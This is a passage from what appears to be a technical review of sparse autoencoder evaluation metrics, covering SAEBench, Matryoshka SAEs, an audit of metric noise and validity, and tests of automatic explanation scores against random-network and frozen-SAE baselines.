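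To test unlearning, SAEBench finds latents that are active on texts about hazardous biology but rarely on ordinary text, and sets them to negative values whenever they activate. With a good SAE, this lowers the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions while preserving at least 99% of its accuracy on unrelated ones. Gemma-2-2B had enough knowledge for only one of the existing unlearning tests, so this metric has a narrow scope.

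Karvonen and colleagues added two metrics of their own because they saw a gap in RAVEL and unlearning. Changing a few latents can alter a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many more. Setting latents to zero is a stricter test, since the concept disappears only if the researcher has found all the latents that carry it.

The first of these, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a deliberately biased classifier. The researchers train it on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. They set to zero the latents most associated with gender and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is the share of the possible improvement that they achieve:

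$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If the biased classifier scores 60%, removing the latents raises it to 74%, and the clean classifier scores 95%, then SCR is $14/35 = 0.40$.

The second, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), uses a set of classes such as five professions, with one classifier for each. The researchers zero the latents most relevant to class $i$ and record the drop in accuracy, $d_{ij}$, of the classifier for class $j$:

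$$\text{TPP} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\; d_{ij} \;-\; \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\; d_{ij}$$

If zeroing the latents for "dentist" lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other classifiers' accuracy by 3 points on average, that class contributes 0.17. Both metrics depend on how many latents the researchers zero. SAEBench covers a range up to 500, and its main results use 20, few enough for a person to inspect by hand.

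### How Matryoshka SAEs work

An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct the activation only once, with all its latents available. A Matryoshka SAE has to do it several times with nested sets of latents, like the Russian dolls it is named after. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 latents and five nested sets. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation without help, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full SAE. The training loss adds up the errors, where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents:

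$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

(The full loss also has a term that keeps latents from going permanently inactive.) The first set is too small to hold a latent for every specific concept, so it does best with latents for general concepts, and later latents can then specialise.

The earlier example of the word "short", with the activation $p + c$ ($p$ for "starts with S" and $c$ for the word itself), shows why the nested loss discourages absorption. Suppose the latent for $p$ is in the first set and the latent for "short" is in a later one. If the "short" latent absorbs the general one, the general latent stays off, so the first set reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the general latent stays on, the first set reconstructs $p$ and its squared error is 1. The full SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly in both cases, and an ordinary SAE's loss counts only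 that full reconstruction. The nested loss also counts the first set's error, so absorption raises it by 1 each time the word appears.

Bussmann and colleagues found the effect in a small language model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a separate latent for each name and still had a general latent that responded to both.

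On Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations slightly less well than a BatchTopK SAE, explaining 70% of the variance rather than 72%. But it had much less absorption, with a score of 0.05 against 0.49 for BatchTopK, and it needed one latent for each first letter where BatchTopK needed about three. At higher L0s, both designs damaged the model's predictions by about the same amount, so the variance that the Matryoshka SAE missed may have had little effect on those predictions. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train.

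The same property should help with SCR and TPP. If one general latent represents "female", a researcher can remove the concept by zeroing that latent, but if the concept is spread over latents for "she", "Lily", "Sue" and hundreds of other words, zeroing 20 of them will leave most of it in place.

### What SAEBench found in 2025

At an L0 below 100, Karvonen and colleagues could clearly rank the seven designs by loss recovered, from best to worst: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal (which changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training) and basic ReLU. The other metrics gave different orders. The Matryoshka SAE, fifth on loss recovered, was best or near best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing at the L0s researchers typically use. P-anneal consistently beat Gated on absorption, though it ranked below Gated on loss recovered. The largest ReLU SAEs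 with an L0 above 200 had the best sparse probing scores, even though ReLU ranked last on loss recovered.

Reconstruction was of some use as a guide. Every newer design beat ReLU on loss recovered and also on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But Karvonen and colleagues often found that the designs intended mainly to improve reconstruction were difficult to tell apart on the rest of the suite, although researchers had put much of their effort into separating them on the reconstruction curve.

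Larger SAEs did better on some metrics and worse on others. As the SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and auto-interpretability generally rose for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. Zeroing 20 latents affects a smaller fraction of a larger SAE, which could by itself lower SCR, so Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison while zeroing from 5 to 500. Most designs without a hierarchy still got worse with size. The researchers suggest that larger SAEs split general concepts into narrower ones, and that Matryoshka training prevents this. In the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents, reconstruction and auto-interpretability also improved with size, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse.

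Some results from 2025 suggested that the metrics needed checking. In the first release of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs appeared to have little absorption. After Karvonen and colleagues changed how they trained these SAEs, ReLU had the most absorption of any design. They traced the earlier result to a large number of latents that never activated. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, possibly because such a small model represents professions and demographics poorly. TPP is meant to measure how well an SAE separates learned concepts, yet SAEs trained on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights, which has no learned concepts, scored higher than SAEs trained on the real model. Karvonen and colleagues cautioned against reading much into this, because classifiers on the random model start from a lower accuracy and the metric was meant for comparisons within one model.

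### How much a score moves when the SAE stays the same

Chanin's audit covers sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and auto-interpretability, plus sae-probes, a 113-dataset version of sparse probing added to SAEBench after the benchmark's publication. It leaves out unlearning, because that metric needs chat models, and absorption, because that metric measures one fault rather than overall quality.

The first test involved no comparison between SAEs at all. Chanin scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times and changed only the random seed, which affects matters such as how the classifiers train and which latents the evaluation samples. From the spread of the five scores one can work out how far apart two SAEs must be before a single run of each is informative. If the standard deviation is $s$, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. With only five runs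 to estimate $s$, the multiplier for 95% confidence is 2.78, so the smallest reliable difference is

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

The table gives this difference for the main metrics. The value for TPP with 10 latents comes from applying the formula to the published standard deviation of 0.010.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
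| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 10 latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, the required difference between two SAEs is larger than the score itself. For sparse probing with one latent, the version in SAEBench's main results, it is 3.5 percentage points, and Karvonen and colleagues had noted that scores on this metric fell in a narrow range. By the same formula, averaging three runs of each SAE would reduce the required difference by about 40%.

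RAVEL's cause and isolation scores each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02 across runs, while their average, the overall RAVEL score, had one of 0.001. If the two scores varied independently, the standard deviation of the average would have been about 0.013, so they must move in opposite directions from run to run. This is probably because the trained mask sometimes transfers more latents, which changes the intended fact more reliably but also disturbs other facts more. The average is dependable for ranking SAEs, but a single run of the cause score is not a reliable measure of how well an edit will work.

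### Scores during training and between similar SAEs

An SAE should improve as it trains, so its score on a good metric should generally rise. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, auto-interpretability and RAVEL's combined score all improved. But SCR and TPP with 500 latents fell for all four SAEs, with TPP falling by 0.026 to 0.062 per billion tokens.

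Zeroing fewer latents changed the results. With 10 zeroed, TPP rose for all four SAEs. SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, but not for the Matryoshka SAEs. If SCR does not measure quality, a researcher who used standard SCR to decide when to stop training a BatchTopK SAE would stop too early.

Chanin treats a steady decline as proof that a metric responds to something other than quality. That seems a little hasty for SCR with 10 latents. Absorption lowers the training loss, so it could grow as an SAE trains, which would make a concept harder to remove with a few latents. The decline in SCR would then reflect a real decline in quality. This defence does not help TPP much, because whether the same SAEs improve or worsen on TPP depends on how many latents the researcher zeroes, and the metric gives users no basis for choosing between the results.

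Those four SAEs were very different. To imitate the small comparisons that researchers usually make, Chanin also trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested sets they sampled at each training step, using three random seeds for each. For every metric, the audit splits the variation in scores into the parts due to the design, the training seed and fluctuation between checkpoints. In simulations with pure noise, the design's share was above 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

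Only 7 of 34 scores passed that threshold. Four were basic measures: squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, and the share of latents that ever activate. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. For SCR with 10 latents, the design accounted for 9% of the variation, the training seed for 45%, and fluctuation between checkpoints for 46%. A team that trained each variant once and chose the one with the best SCR score would therefore be choosing mostly by chance.

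The metrics also disagreed with one another. Chanin measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two metrics put the SAEs in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The average correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 across the four very different SAEs and 0.08 across the four similar ones. Sparse probing with one latent and with ten latents, two settings of the same test, had a correlation of −0.4. Any single correlation is rough because four SAEs can be ordered in only a few ways, but the 0.08 average covers 17 metrics and shows almost no agreement.

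Squared error was among the most precise scores in the audit and ranked the four similar SAEs identically for all three seeds. A team that wants a reliable score for small differences between SAEs will therefore be inclined to return to reconstruction, even though it can favour an SAE with the wrong latents.

### Checking the metrics against known features

To check whether a metric measures the right thing, a researcher needs artificial data with known features. The features in the 3,200-feature test described earlier had no correlations or hierarchy. The data in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is closer to what researchers think happens in a language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. A few features are common, most are rare, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds belong to 128 family trees, in which a child feature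 can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together.

The recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because SAEs for language models are probably too small as well. Two scores measure their true quality. The first pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity in direction is as high as possible, and averages the similarity over the pairs. The second treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and computes its F1 score. An SAE could do well on one and badly on the other, for instance if its latents pointed in the right directions but were active too often.

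Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, covering five designs and seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. The audit also included a hand-built oracle SAE whose 4,096 latents exactly matched the 4,096 most common features. Chanin tested whether SAEs with better true quality also scored better on the metrics.

Sparse probing did fairly well. With 16 latents, its rank correlation with the first measure of quality, directional similarity, was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on whether the task involved one feature or a combination. But its accuracy tended to hit a ceiling. Nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on the single-feature tasks, even though their directional similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the metric could not separate good SAEs from better ones.

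TPP in its standard form had a correlation of −0.03 with directional similarity. Its correlation with the F1 score was −0.69, so SAEs whose latents were better detectors tended to get worse TPP scores. TPP did better, with a correlation of 0.42, on a control task that used rare features the SAEs were too small to represent, although a useful metric should have done worse on that task.

The results for SCR were mixed. With 10 latents, its correlation with directional similarity was 0.65, as high as for some versions of sparse probing. Yet the oracle, which is perfect by construction, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is likely because the oracle keeps each feature in a single latent, so zeroing 10 latents to remove one feature also removes several unrelated features, which may include evidence for what the classifier is supposed to detect. An SAE that spreads the feature over 10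 latents loses less of this other information. If so, SCR works up to a point and then penalises the concentration it was designed to reward. That would also explain why the correlation turned negative when the researcher zeroed more latents, reaching −0.64 at 500. Those 500 are 12% of the latents in the artificial test but less than 1% in an SAE with 65,000, so the effect may not be the same size there. However, SCR with 500 latents also fell during training on Gemma.

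When Chanin changed how often features were active or how much their strengths varied, the correlation for standard SCR ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Each variation had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation over five items can shift a lot by chance, so the oracle result is the more convincing objection to SCR.

Another of the audit's checks shows a drawback of its recommendation to drop SCR and TPP. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that every latent was active in the right places but added a wrong direction to the reconstruction. Sparse probing, sae-probes and auto-interpretability hardly changed, because they depend only on when latents are active. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, TPP from 0.046 to 0.004 and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. Without SCR and TPP, RAVEL would be the only one of the six audited metrics left to detect wrong directions. Reconstruction scores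 would detect a shuffled decoder, but they are known to miss subtler errors such as absorption.

The audit has other limits, most of which Chanin lists. The training experiments used only one language model, Gemma-2-2B, and the four very different SAEs were trained from one seed each. The comparison of similar SAEs used three seeds, the minimum for dividing up the variation between them, and those SAEs were trained on only 300 million tokens, so they may not have finished improving. The audit could not test auto-interpretability or RAVEL on the artificial data, because both need real text and a real model. Chanin also co-designed the artificial data, so a replication on data designed by someone else would be valuable.

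### How much of the Matryoshka result survives

In 2025 the Matryoshka SAE scored best on five metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. The TPP result should no longer count for much, because in the artificial test TPP did not track quality at its standard setting, which is close to the 20 latents SAEBench used for its main results.

The SCR result is harder to dismiss completely. Karvonen and colleagues reported that hierarchical designs led by 30–40% on SCR and absorption, which is unlikely to be noise, and with 20 latents SCR still correlated positively with quality in the main artificial test. But with 10 latents, SCR fell steadily during training for BatchTopK and not for Matryoshka, so the size of the Matryoshka lead depends partly on how long the researcher trains the SAEs. SCR shows that Matryoshka SAEs differ from the others in some way that affects how easily a concept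 can be removed, but not that their latents are closer to the model's own features.

RAVEL provides the strongest support among the audited metrics. Its scores have little noise, improve with training and can separate similar SAEs. However, no one has checked it against known features, and SAEBench's version covers only facts about cities and Nobel laureates. Sparse probing provides less support. Karvonen and colleagues describe the Matryoshka SAE as only near best on it, and they used the noisy version of the metric.

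The audit did not examine absorption, where the Matryoshka SAE had its clearest win. The 2025 absorption figures come from a single spelling task, and inactive latents had already produced one false result on this metric. But Bussmann and colleagues also tested the design on artificial data with 20 known features arranged in a tree. The ordinary SAE's parent latents switched off when their children were active, while the Matryoshka SAE's stayed on. The evidence that Matryoshka training reduces absorption is therefore good, but the design was built to do that, and reducing absorption does not by itself show that it produces better SAEs overall.

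The finding about size needs the most revision. Karvonen and colleagues wrote that Matryoshka was the only design whose disentanglement improved as SAEs grew, but the improvement they cited was in SCR. On absorption, Matryoshka SAEs also got worse with size, though much more slowly than the others. Without SCR, the evidence suggests that large Matryoshka SAEs avoid most of the harm that size does to other designs, which is still a practical reason to use them. Later work repeated the broader claim. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists the removal of spurious correlations and targeted concepts among the design's strengths, though it adds that Matryoshka training does not guarantee that the same useful features reappear across runs.

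Newer evidence that does not depend on SCR or TPP also supports the central claim of 2025, that the design with the better reconstruction can have the worse latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on their artificial data, where the true features are known, with five seeds at each sparsity level. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both measures of true quality despite poor explained variance. They did less well at low L0s, apparently because many of their latents never activated. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, improved reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features and did not learn the features themselves.

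How far this favours Matryoshka SAEs on real models depends on how hierarchical those models' features are. Two thirds of the artificial features are arranged in family trees, the structure Matryoshka training was designed to handle. The toolkit lets researchers change any part of the data. If Matryoshka SAEs led on a version without the trees, that would be much stronger evidence that the design is better in general.

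## Automatic explanation scores tested against random baselines

Auto-interpretability did fairly well in Chanin's audit, though the audit could not check it against known features. Other researchers have tested it by randomizing part of the system. If an SAE with random parts, or one trained on a random network, scores as well as an ordinary SAE, a high score is poor evidence that the SAE has found something the language model learned.

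### How a language model describes and scores a latent

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) introduced the method and applied it to the 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. GPT-4 read texts on which a neuron was active, wrote a short description, and used the description to predict the neuron's activity on other texts.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to SAEs. They recorded each latent's activations on 10 million tokens of text. Then they showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent was active, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed, and asked for a concise description. Descriptions based on the passages with the highest activations were specific but missed weaker activations, while those based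 on passages from the whole range were sometimes too broad to be informative.

A scoring model then receives the description and has to predict where the latent is active on new text. There are three common tests:

- In simulation, the scoring model predicts the latent's value on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real values.
- In detection, it reads whole passages and picks out those in which the latent is active.
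- In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on tokens where the latent is active.

Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama would cost between $3,600 and $18,700 by simulation, compared with about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing.

Researchers usually report detection and fuzzing scores as accuracy or as AUROC, the probability that the scoring model rates a random active example above a random inactive one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both when half the examples are active.

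EleutherAI, the research group that maintains the scoring software, uses a variant of the earlier "stop" example in which the latent is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a detection test has ten inactive passages and ten active ones, six containing "don't stop" and four containing "won't stop". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad, while "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow.

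If the inactive passages are random, probably none of them contains "stop". The broad description then gets all 20 passages right and scores 1.00, while the narrow one misses the four with "won't stop" and scores 0.80. If five of the inactive passages instead mention a bus stop, the broad description wrongly covers those five and scores 0.75, while the narrow one still scores 0.80. The researcher's choice of inactive passages can therefore change which description scores higher, and Paulo and colleagues say this choice needs more work.

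Explanations with high scores can still produce many false positives. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's descriptions of the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as best explained. The descriptions predicted when those neurons were active with a precision of 0.64, so about a third of the predicted activations were wrong.

Individual latents' scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between latents, and treated anything below 0.5 as poor reliability. When they changed only the random sample of passages, this share for SAEs on Pythia-160M was 0.35 for fuzzing, 0.18 for detection and about zero for simulation. The ten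 latents with the best detection scores on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

Averages over many latents were more stable, with mean detection scores staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different bodies of text. A list of a model's most interpretable latents therefore deserves little trust, but comparing averages, as the random-baseline studies do, can still be informative.

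### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on four altered versions of each model:

- the model as it was before any training;
- a version with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, including the embeddings, which turn each token into a vector;
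- a version with the same replacement everywhere except the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens;
- a control with all the trained weights, but with a fresh random vector in place of a token's embedding each time the token appears.

They expected the control to score at chance, because a word in it never has the same vector twice. The first three versions have learned at most the embeddings, so a score that detects learned concepts should be much lower for them than for the trained model.

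Each SAE was a TopK SAE with 32 active latents and 64 times as many latents as the activation had dimensions. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE and scored them, mainly by fuzzing. On the largest model, the fuzzing curves for the trained network and the three randomised ones overlapped, and the control was near chance. Detection gave similar results. The randomised networks were also closer to the trained one than to the control in explained variance. Heap and colleagues did not compare loss recovered, which is not meaningful for a random network because the network predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

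The overlap in scores between trained and randomised models persisted with more training data and with different SAE sizes and sparsities. On Pythia-1B, very small SAEs with two latents per dimension and only four active at a time had clearly worse explained variance and loss recovered, but their auto-interpretability scores barely changed. The overlap was weaker for small language models. Randomised versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low, and the gap between randomised and trained models narrowed as model size increased.

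The trained and random networks did differ in how concentrated their latents were on single tokens. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the passages where it was most active and worked out the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token $t$. They then calculated the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t.$$

A latent that is active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained network, but was generally lower and did not rise in the randomised networks.

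Individual latents from the 6.9-billion-parameter model show the same thing. In the fully randomised network, one latent was active on "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Andersen" and "Christian leaders", so it responded to the token regardless of meaning. By contrast, a latent in layer 8 of the trained network was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

In the randomised networks, latents that activated on many different tokens tended to score badly. The trained network had some latents that activated on many tokens and still matched their descriptions. Researchers hope to find latents like these, but the average score doesn't show whether an SAE has any.

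### What a random network preserves

A latent that is active on "tasks" in a random network really is active on "tasks", so its description deserves a high score. The network did not have to learn anything for this to happen. Take an activation that is again a sparse mixture of features, $x = Dz + \epsilon$, with directions $D$, strengths $z$ and noise $\epsilon$. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

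$$Wx = (WD)z + W\epsilon.$$

The directions have changed but the strengths $z$ are the same, and just as sparse. If the input contains a separate signal for each token, the output can contain one too, and an SAE may find it.

Real networks also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small untrained networks with a ReLU. Relatively few latents could still reconstruct the outputs, even when the input was Gaussian noise with no features in it. The noise result suggests that a random network may also create sparse structure. The researchers did not determine which effect matters more in Pythia.

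The control supports the idea that tokens explain much of the result. It has all the trained weights but no fixed vector for each token, and it scored near chance, whereas the randomised networks, which have fixed vectors but no trained layers, scored well. The comparison is imperfect because a trained network that receives noise also cannot do its normal work, but it still shows that consistent token vectors are enough for a high score even when the layers are random.

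The results from random networks therefore show that a high auto-interpretability score is not enough to conclude that a network learned or uses the concept described. They don't show that the score is a bad measure of whether a description predicts when a latent is active, which is all it literally measures. OpenAI had given a related warning in 2023, that even a high-scoring explanation only describes a correlation.

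Researchers still rely on automatic explanation scores. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a language model in which only a few neurons in each group can be active at once. Its neurons scored 0.866, against 0.667 for a dense model of the same width and 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss. The sparse neurons seem easier to describe, but a sparsity rule could raise the score just by making more neurons respond to single tokens. Comparing with an untrained network under the same rule would show how much of the gain comes from that.

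### Tests that did separate trained from random

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared a trained one-layer model with a random one and found that auto-interpretability scores differed between the two. The SAE on the random model found many single-token latents, for words such as "file" and "nature". Bricken and colleagues could not interpret its other latents, which were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material such as code. Heap and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results, in which the gap between trained and random models was also wider for small models. Both studies found single-token latents in random networks, so they disagree more about whether the average score reveals what these networks contain than about the contents themselves.

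Board games gave a clearer separation. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on models that predict the next move in chess or Othello. The models are given only a list of moves, but the researchers know the board position after each one, so they had a list of concepts to look for, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 concepts of this kind, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

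Coverage is the F1 score of the latent that best detects each concept, averaged over the concepts. Board reconstruction measures how well latents that are at least 95% precise for some concept on 1,000 games predict the whole board in 1,000 other games. SAEs on the trained chess model scored considerably higher than SAEs on a model with random weights.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the data explains the difference. Useful concepts in language tend to be rare, so sparse structure in the text lines up with meaning, but this may not hold in chess. The choice of score probably matters at least as much. Coverage counts only concepts on the list, and a network often has to combine several moves to compute where a piece is. Auto-interpretability counts any pattern a language model can describe, including one in the input tokens. Running auto-interpretability on the random chess model would help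 distinguish the two explanations.

Results on image models give some support for using a list of concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that links images and text, with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Scores based on matching latents to labelled concepts dropped sharply in both random conditions. One existing metric hardly changed in either, and another was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. However, a list only covers concepts the researcher thought of, and people use SAEs partly to find concepts nobody expected.

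Paulo and colleagues instead scored a description by how well it accounts for how the model's output changes when a researcher increases the latent's activation. These scores were higher for a trained SAE than for a randomly initialised one. They correlated slightly negatively with fuzzing scores, partly because some latents have a simple effect on the output but are hard to describe from the text that activates them. One latent in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words about reputation, although its detection score was only 0.6.

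### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random. This experiment, which accompanied their test on synthetic features, asks whether an SAE needs to learn its latents to score well. They built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder gives each latent a random direction that never changes. Training can adjust only the encoder, which decides when the latent is active.
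- The frozen encoder does the reverse. Each latent responds to a fixed random projection of the activation, and training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts from random directions and lets each one move during training, as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.

For the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen latents per SAE and then predicted which of 100 passages activated each one. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. In the summary results, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing with RAVEL. On these figures, learning seems to add almost nothing.

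But no single baseline achieved all of these scores. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. The following results are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
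| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

RAVEL averages its cause and isolation scores, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. This makes the differences between the editing scores larger than they look. The frozen decoder improved on 0.5 by about a quarter as much as the trained SAE did, and the frozen encoder by about two thirds as much. On layer 19, the fully trained SAE scored only 0.512, so the close match with the baselines there means little.

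Sparse probing is the more convincing case. Guessing scores 0.5 here too, and the frozen encoder, whose detectors are random, reached 0.638. Korznikov and colleagues point out that an SAE with 73,728 latents will contain some that match a concept by chance, and the test uses the best one. Across all their models and baselines, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, so training usually helped, but not by much.

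The soft-frozen decoder looks most like a trained SAE because it is the least random of the three. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start $r$ has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where training can choose $u$ to be any direction perpendicular to $r$. If $u$ points along a feature of the model, the latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is nearly 30 times what chance would give.

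Korznikov and colleagues argue that this baseline cannot learn meaningful directions, because the chance that any given feature lies within the permitted range of some latent is less than 1 in $10^{315}$. This low probability rules out a close match, but a latent whose similarity to a feature is 0.6 can still carry a lot of information about it.

In the researchers' ablation, fixed, uniformly random directions gave an explained variance of 0.43 and an editing score of 0.56. Letting each direction turn by up to 18 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.95) raised these to 0.69 and 0.68. The usual cosine similarity limit of 0.8 allows turns of up to 37 degrees. The researchers chose that limit partly because ordinary SAEs also stay near their starting directions early in training, when explained variance has already reached 0.80 out of a final 0.86. A soft-frozen SAE therefore resembles an ordinary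 SAE that stopped training early, so its good scores are weak evidence of what random directions can do.

Another problem with using either decoder baseline to test interpretability scores is that both have a fully trained encoder. Chanin's shuffled decoder showed that these scores depend only on when a latent is active, so a good description of a frozen-decoder latent describes a learned detector. Such a description still shows that a latent can be easy to describe even when its decoder direction is arbitrary, which matters to anyone who plans to change the model's behaviour by adding that direction.

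The frozen encoder is the strictest of the three baselines for auto-interpretability, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.88. Even those 30% may not be accidents of scoring, because the activations come from a trained model and a random projection of them can pick up something the model learned. Heap and colleagues found that legible latents don't require a trained language model, and the frozen encoder's results suggest that some don't require a trained encoder either, though most do.

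### Frequent latents that the average hides

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that the usual average counts every latent equally, however often it is active. They recommend also reporting a version weighted by frequency. If latent $i$ has the score $s_i$ and is active on a fraction $f_i$ of tokens, the weighted score is

$$S_{\text{freq}} = \frac{\sum_i f_i s_i}{\sum_i f_i}.$$

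The sum in the denominator is L0, so this is the expected score of a latent picked at random from those active on a typical token.

Their extreme case is an SAE in which most latents each detect one specific pair of words, while a small group does nearly all the reconstruction. Suppose 9,900 latents detect word pairs, score 0.9 and are each active on one token in 100,000. Another 100 latents are uninterpretable, score 0 and are each active on half of all tokens. The ordinary average is 0.89. But on a typical token, about 50 of the uninterpretable latents are active and only 0.1 of the others, so someone reading the active latents would understand almost none of them, and the weighted score is 0.002.

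Real SAEs have a milder form of this problem. Penalizing L0 does little to prevent it, because one latent active on half of all tokens adds as much to L0 as 500 latents that are each active on one token in a thousand. Smith and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, adding a penalty that grows with the square of a latent's frequency. This removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction slightly worse.

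The ordinary average showed no clear pattern across the designs compared, though Gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly higher. The weighted average fell for nearly all designs as L0 rose, but the SAEs with the new penalty became more interpretable at high L0s. In every SAE examined, frequent latents tended to score worse than rare ones.

The weighted score can also be gamed. Smith and colleagues warn that their penalty may split a frequent, uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Some frequent latents may also represent something real that nobody knows how to describe. Weighting also doesn't fix the problem of single-token latents, since a latent for a common word such as "the" would be easy to explain and count heavily. Both random-baseline studies sampled latents at random without weighting by frequency, so neither shows how trained and random versions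 compare on the latents that are active most of the time.

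## What people's ratings of legibility show

Automatic explanation scores come from a language model instead of a human reader. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, call human evaluation the gold standard and accept language models as raters only to the extent that they agree with people. But a person can report several things about an explanation, and user studies since 2020 have found that these reports are often inconsistent with each other.

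### Clarity, felt understanding and prediction

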